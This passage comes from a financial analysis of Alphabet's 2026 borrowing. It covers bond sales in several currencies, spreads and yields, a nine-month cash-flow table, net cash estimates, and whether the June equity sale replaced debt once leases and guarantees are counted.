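| November, euros | €6 billion | about $6.7 billion | more than €17 billion | – |
| November, Hong Kong dollars | – | – | – | 4.35% (two years) to 5.20% (ten years) |
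| November, Singapore dollars | – | – | – | 2.50% (two years) to 3.80% (30 years) |
| November, Canadian dollars | C$6 billion | $4.2 billion | – | – |

In August, investors ordered $4.60 of Alphabet's dollar bonds for each dollar sold, down from $5.20 in February but well above the $2.50 for Amazon's sale in July. Alphabet's four dollar bond sales since the start of 2025 grew each time, from about $5 billion to $25 billion. If Alphabet had wanted to use its new equity to borrow less in dollars, the August sale would probably have been smaller than February's.

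Alphabet's banks told investors that it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year. Alphabet had already sold dollar bonds twice in 2025 and twice in 2026, though The Next Web presents this as a new habit. The announcement made the next sale easier to predict, so investors might be less inclined to hold back money in case of a very large, unexpected sale like Amazon's in July. The plan doesn't cover the size of each sale or how often Alphabet will borrow in other currencies.

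Alphabet's first sale of Kangaroo bonds, which are Australian dollar bonds sold by foreign borrowers, drew higher peak orders than any other sale in that currency by a company or bank. GlobalCapital's *Alphabet should build the Kangaroo market, not drain it* warned that sales this large could crowd out smaller borrowers. A sale of ordinary size in New York can use up much of the money available in a smaller market. One banker suggested that Alphabet should borrow smaller amounts in Australian dollars more often.

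The November euro sale was a better test of investors' confidence, because it came two trading days after Alphabet's shares fell 12.64%. Investors ordered about 2.8 times as many bonds as Alphabet offered, compared with about twice as many in May. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the new bonds mature in two to 19 years. Shareholders and lenders could reasonably react differently to the October results, because slower growth in Search reduces the value of the shares but barely affects whether Alphabet can repay a bond in 2031.

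Ten days later, Alphabet priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). A 30-year bond in Singapore dollars pays 3.80%, much less than Alphabet's US debt, but interest rates in Singapore are lower for all borrowers. If Alphabet swapped the debt into US dollars, it would lose most of the apparent saving.

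Alphabet finished the month with four Canadian dollar bonds, priced on November 19. Moody's rated its debt Aa2 and S&P rated it AA+, both with stable outlooks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Neither rating had changed after five months of extra borrowing and two quarters of negative free cash flow.

### Did borrowing become more expensive?

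Investors demanded higher yields from Alphabet later in the year than in February. Part of the increase came from a rise in government bond yields. The rest came from a wider spread over those yields, and only that part could be a sign that investors had become warier of lending to Alphabet.

Alphabet sold 40-year bonds in both February and August, and the spread rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the two sales, to 1.3. The banks first offered 1.55 points in August, then lowered the spread when the orders came in. Even so, Alphabet had to offer higher yields than some of its existing bonds paid.

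If the same increase applied to the whole $25 billion, Alphabet would pay about $88 million more a year than at February's spreads. That estimate is probably too high, because spreads on shorter bonds are smaller and usually move less. Even $88 million would be a minor expense for a company whose operations bring in $42 billion of cash in a weak quarter.

Rising government bond yields have made borrowing more expensive for Alphabet. Kitson reports that an Alphabet bond paying 4.1% a year and due in 2031 traded at 95.43 cents on the dollar on November 2. Alphabet probably sold the bond in February, since a five-year bond sold then would be due in early 2031. Companies usually set a bond's interest rate close to the yield investors require when it is sold, so the yield in February was probably about 4.1%. A buyer paying 95.43 cents would earn about 5.3% a year until the bond matured.

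The yield on this bond had therefore risen by about 1.2 points in nine months. If its spread widened by 0.35 points, as the 40-year bond's did, rising government yields caused the other 0.85 points, or about 70% of the increase. This split is rough because technology bonds weakened again in October, so this bond's spread may have widened by more. But the spread on a five-year bond would have had to widen by more than 0.6 points to account for half of the increase.

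Any new US dollar borrower faced most of that extra cost, whatever it planned to do with the money. The higher yields also make the June share sale look better timed than it did at the time. Alphabet raised $50 billion from shareholders before its share price fell and its borrowing costs rose, though nothing suggests it foresaw either.

### Where the money came from in 2026

The table combines the first-half cash flow statement with third-quarter figures from Rijo and opencapital.sh's *Alphabet Inc. GOOG Cash Flow Statement*, which draws on the company's filings. The table counts all new debt as a source of cash and repayments as a use.

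| $ billion | January–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | | | |
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | 42.3 | 127.1 |
| New debt | 56.2 | 29.0 | 85.2 |
| New shares and preferred stock | 49.6 | 12.4 | 62.0 |
| Stakes in subsidiaries | 3.8 | – | 3.8 |
| **Total** | **194.4** | **83.7** | **278.1** |
| **Uses** | | | |
| Capex | 80.6 | 51.4 | 132.0 |
| Acquisitions, first half only | 33.7 | – | 33.7 |
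| Stakes in private companies, first half only | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| Securities and all other investments | 11.1 | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| Debt repayments | 5.3 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Dividends | 5.2 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Employee share awards and other financing | 12.7 | 5.4 | 18.1 |
| Added to cash | 25.2 | 0.4 | 25.6 |
| **Total** | **194.4** | **83.7** | **278.1** |

The $20.0 billion of other investments in the third quarter covers everything Alphabet invested in apart from capex. It could include acquisitions, stakes in private companies or government bonds that Alphabet could sell the next day. Small differences in the totals come from rounding and exchange rates.

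Operating cash flow supplied 46% of the money, debt 31% and equity 22%. After repayments, Alphabet raised $76 billion from lenders and $62 billion from shareholders, or about $1.20 of debt for each dollar of equity. JPMorgan forecasts about $5 of investment-grade bonds for each dollar of equity across the AI industry. Alphabet relied much more on shareholders, even though it is one of the companies best able to borrow.

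Over the nine months, capex exceeded operating cash flow by only $4.8 billion, so capex alone created little need for outside money. Acquisitions and stakes in private companies took at least $54 billion, so most of what Alphabet raised in this period either paid for these deals or added to its savings. The table doesn't show which source paid for which use.

### Debt and net cash

Whether the equity sale replaced borrowing depends partly on whether one measures debt or net cash (cash and securities minus debt). When a company sells shares and keeps the money, its net cash rises but its debt doesn't fall. If it sells bonds and keeps the money, it has more debt and the same net cash.

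Alphabet's cash and securities rose from $126.8 billion at the end of December to $242.5 billion at the end of June, but that increase overstates how much it saved. Alphabet added only about $35 billion of cash and purchased securities. The remaining increase of about $81 billion came from changes in the value or classification of investments. Most of it is probably the stake in SpaceX, which Alphabet could count as a marketable security once SpaceX went public. Alphabet couldn't readily spend that stake on servers, and its value moves with SpaceX's share price. The estimates below leave out the $81 billion.

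| $ billion | March 31 | June 30 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 81 | 101 | 126 |
| Cash and securities, excluding the $81 billion | 127 | 162 | 162–182 |
| **Net cash** | **46** | **61** | **36–56** |

Alphabet owed about $100 billion just before the share sale, and its debt rose by about a quarter in the following four months. Long-term debt at the end of September was reportedly about 5.8 times its level a year earlier.

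The range for September reflects the $20.0 billion of unspecified investments. If Alphabet put all of it into securities it could easily sell, net cash was about $56 billion. If it spent all of it on acquisitions and private companies, net cash was about $36 billion. The Next Web, citing investors, gave a figure of nearly $49 billion in August.

On either assumption, Alphabet's net cash in September was within about $10 billion of its March level. The money from shareholders had roughly covered the negative free cash flow, the new stakes, the dividends and the taxes on employees' shares. Bondholders did not get the much larger cushion some had hoped for, but they had also seen little sign yet of the deterioration in Alphabet's finances that others had feared.

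The balance was likely to worsen by the end of the year. If operating cash flow stayed at $42.3 billion in the fourth quarter, capex would exceed it by $21–31 billion. Dividends and employees' taxes would take about another $8 billion. Without any new investments or share sales, Alphabet would finish 2026 with between $3 billion of net debt and $27 billion of net cash.

### What would Alphabet have done without the shares?

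By the end of September, Alphabet had raised about $61 billion by selling shares and preferred stock, after paying for the capped calls. Without that money, the company could have borrowed the same amount, used its savings or spent less.

| September 30, $ billion | What happened | No equity, same borrowing | No equity, $61 billion more debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 126 | 126 | 187 |
| Cash and securities, as above | 162–182 | 101–121 | 162–182 |
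| Net cash | 36 to 56 | −25 to −5 | −25 to −5 |

Alphabet did not need the equity to get through September. Without the equity sale, but with the same bond sales and spending, it would still have had more than $100 billion in cash and securities (middle column), compared with $127 billion at the start of the year.

If Alphabet had preferred to keep those savings, it would have had to borrow nearly 50% more in total. Borrowing another $61 billion during the summer would have been possible but awkward, because it would have required more than two extra debt sales the size of August's when investors were asking for higher yields from every hyperscaler. The extra yield would still have cost Alphabet little.

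In both cases, net debt would have been $61 billion higher. In that sense, the equity replaced borrowing dollar for dollar, as long as Alphabet would have spent the same amount without it.

The main uncertainty is whether Alphabet would have spent as much without the sale. About seven weeks after the sale, Alphabet raised its capex forecast by $15 billion. If the sale caused the whole increase, only about $46 billion of the $61 billion replaced debt or preserved savings, and $15 billion paid for extra spending. The sale would have increased Alphabet's net debt only if it led to more than $61 billion of extra spending. Nothing in the 2026 figures is close to that, but the sale may also have encouraged Alphabet to plan more spending for 2027 and later.

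The timing of Alphabet's bond sales gives some indirect evidence that it treated the share sale as an addition to its existing borrowing plan. It sold bonds every three months from November 2025 through November 2026, continuing after the June share sale. If Alphabet had meant to use equity instead of debt, it might have skipped the August bond sale, particularly with about $160 billion of cash and securities available.

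But a steady pattern doesn't show how large the August and November sales would have been without the equity sale. Net borrowing was $29.9 billion in the first quarter, $21.1 billion in the second and $25.4 billion in the third, so it stayed fairly level while the cash deficit grew. The equity may have covered the growth in the deficit, or Alphabet might have borrowed $25 billion anyway and let its savings fall. Only the company's internal plans from May, before it decided on the equity sale, could show which explanation is right, and Alphabet has not published them or a target for its debt.

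### Leases and guarantees

Bonds are only part of what Alphabet has promised to pay. At the end of September it had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centers and energy, according to Rijo. It had also provided $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

Together these came to $229 billion, up from about $119 billion in the spring. That $110 billion increase is nearly twice what Alphabet had raised from shareholders and more than four times the rise in its debt since June 1. A lease lets a company use a data center without borrowing to build one, but the company still has to make payments every year. If these fixed commitments are counted along with debt, the equity sale did not replace borrowing.

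Adding the full $229 billion to Alphabet's debt would overstate what it owes. The lease payments are spread over many years, so they are worth less today than their total. Alphabet may also never have to pay under the guarantees.

Still, the equity could matter more for Alphabet's credit rating once these commitments are counted alongside its bonds. S&P might downgrade the company if its net debt exceeds a year's EBITDA, or about $190 billion at the pace of the first nine months of 2026. Without the equity, Alphabet's ordinary net debt would have been at most $25 billion in September, far below that level. If S&P counted every lease and guarantee in full, net debt would have been $173–193 billion with the equity and $234–254 billion without it. S&P is very unlikely to count them all, but the more it counts, the more the $61 billion in equity helps Alphabet keep borrowing without a downgrade.
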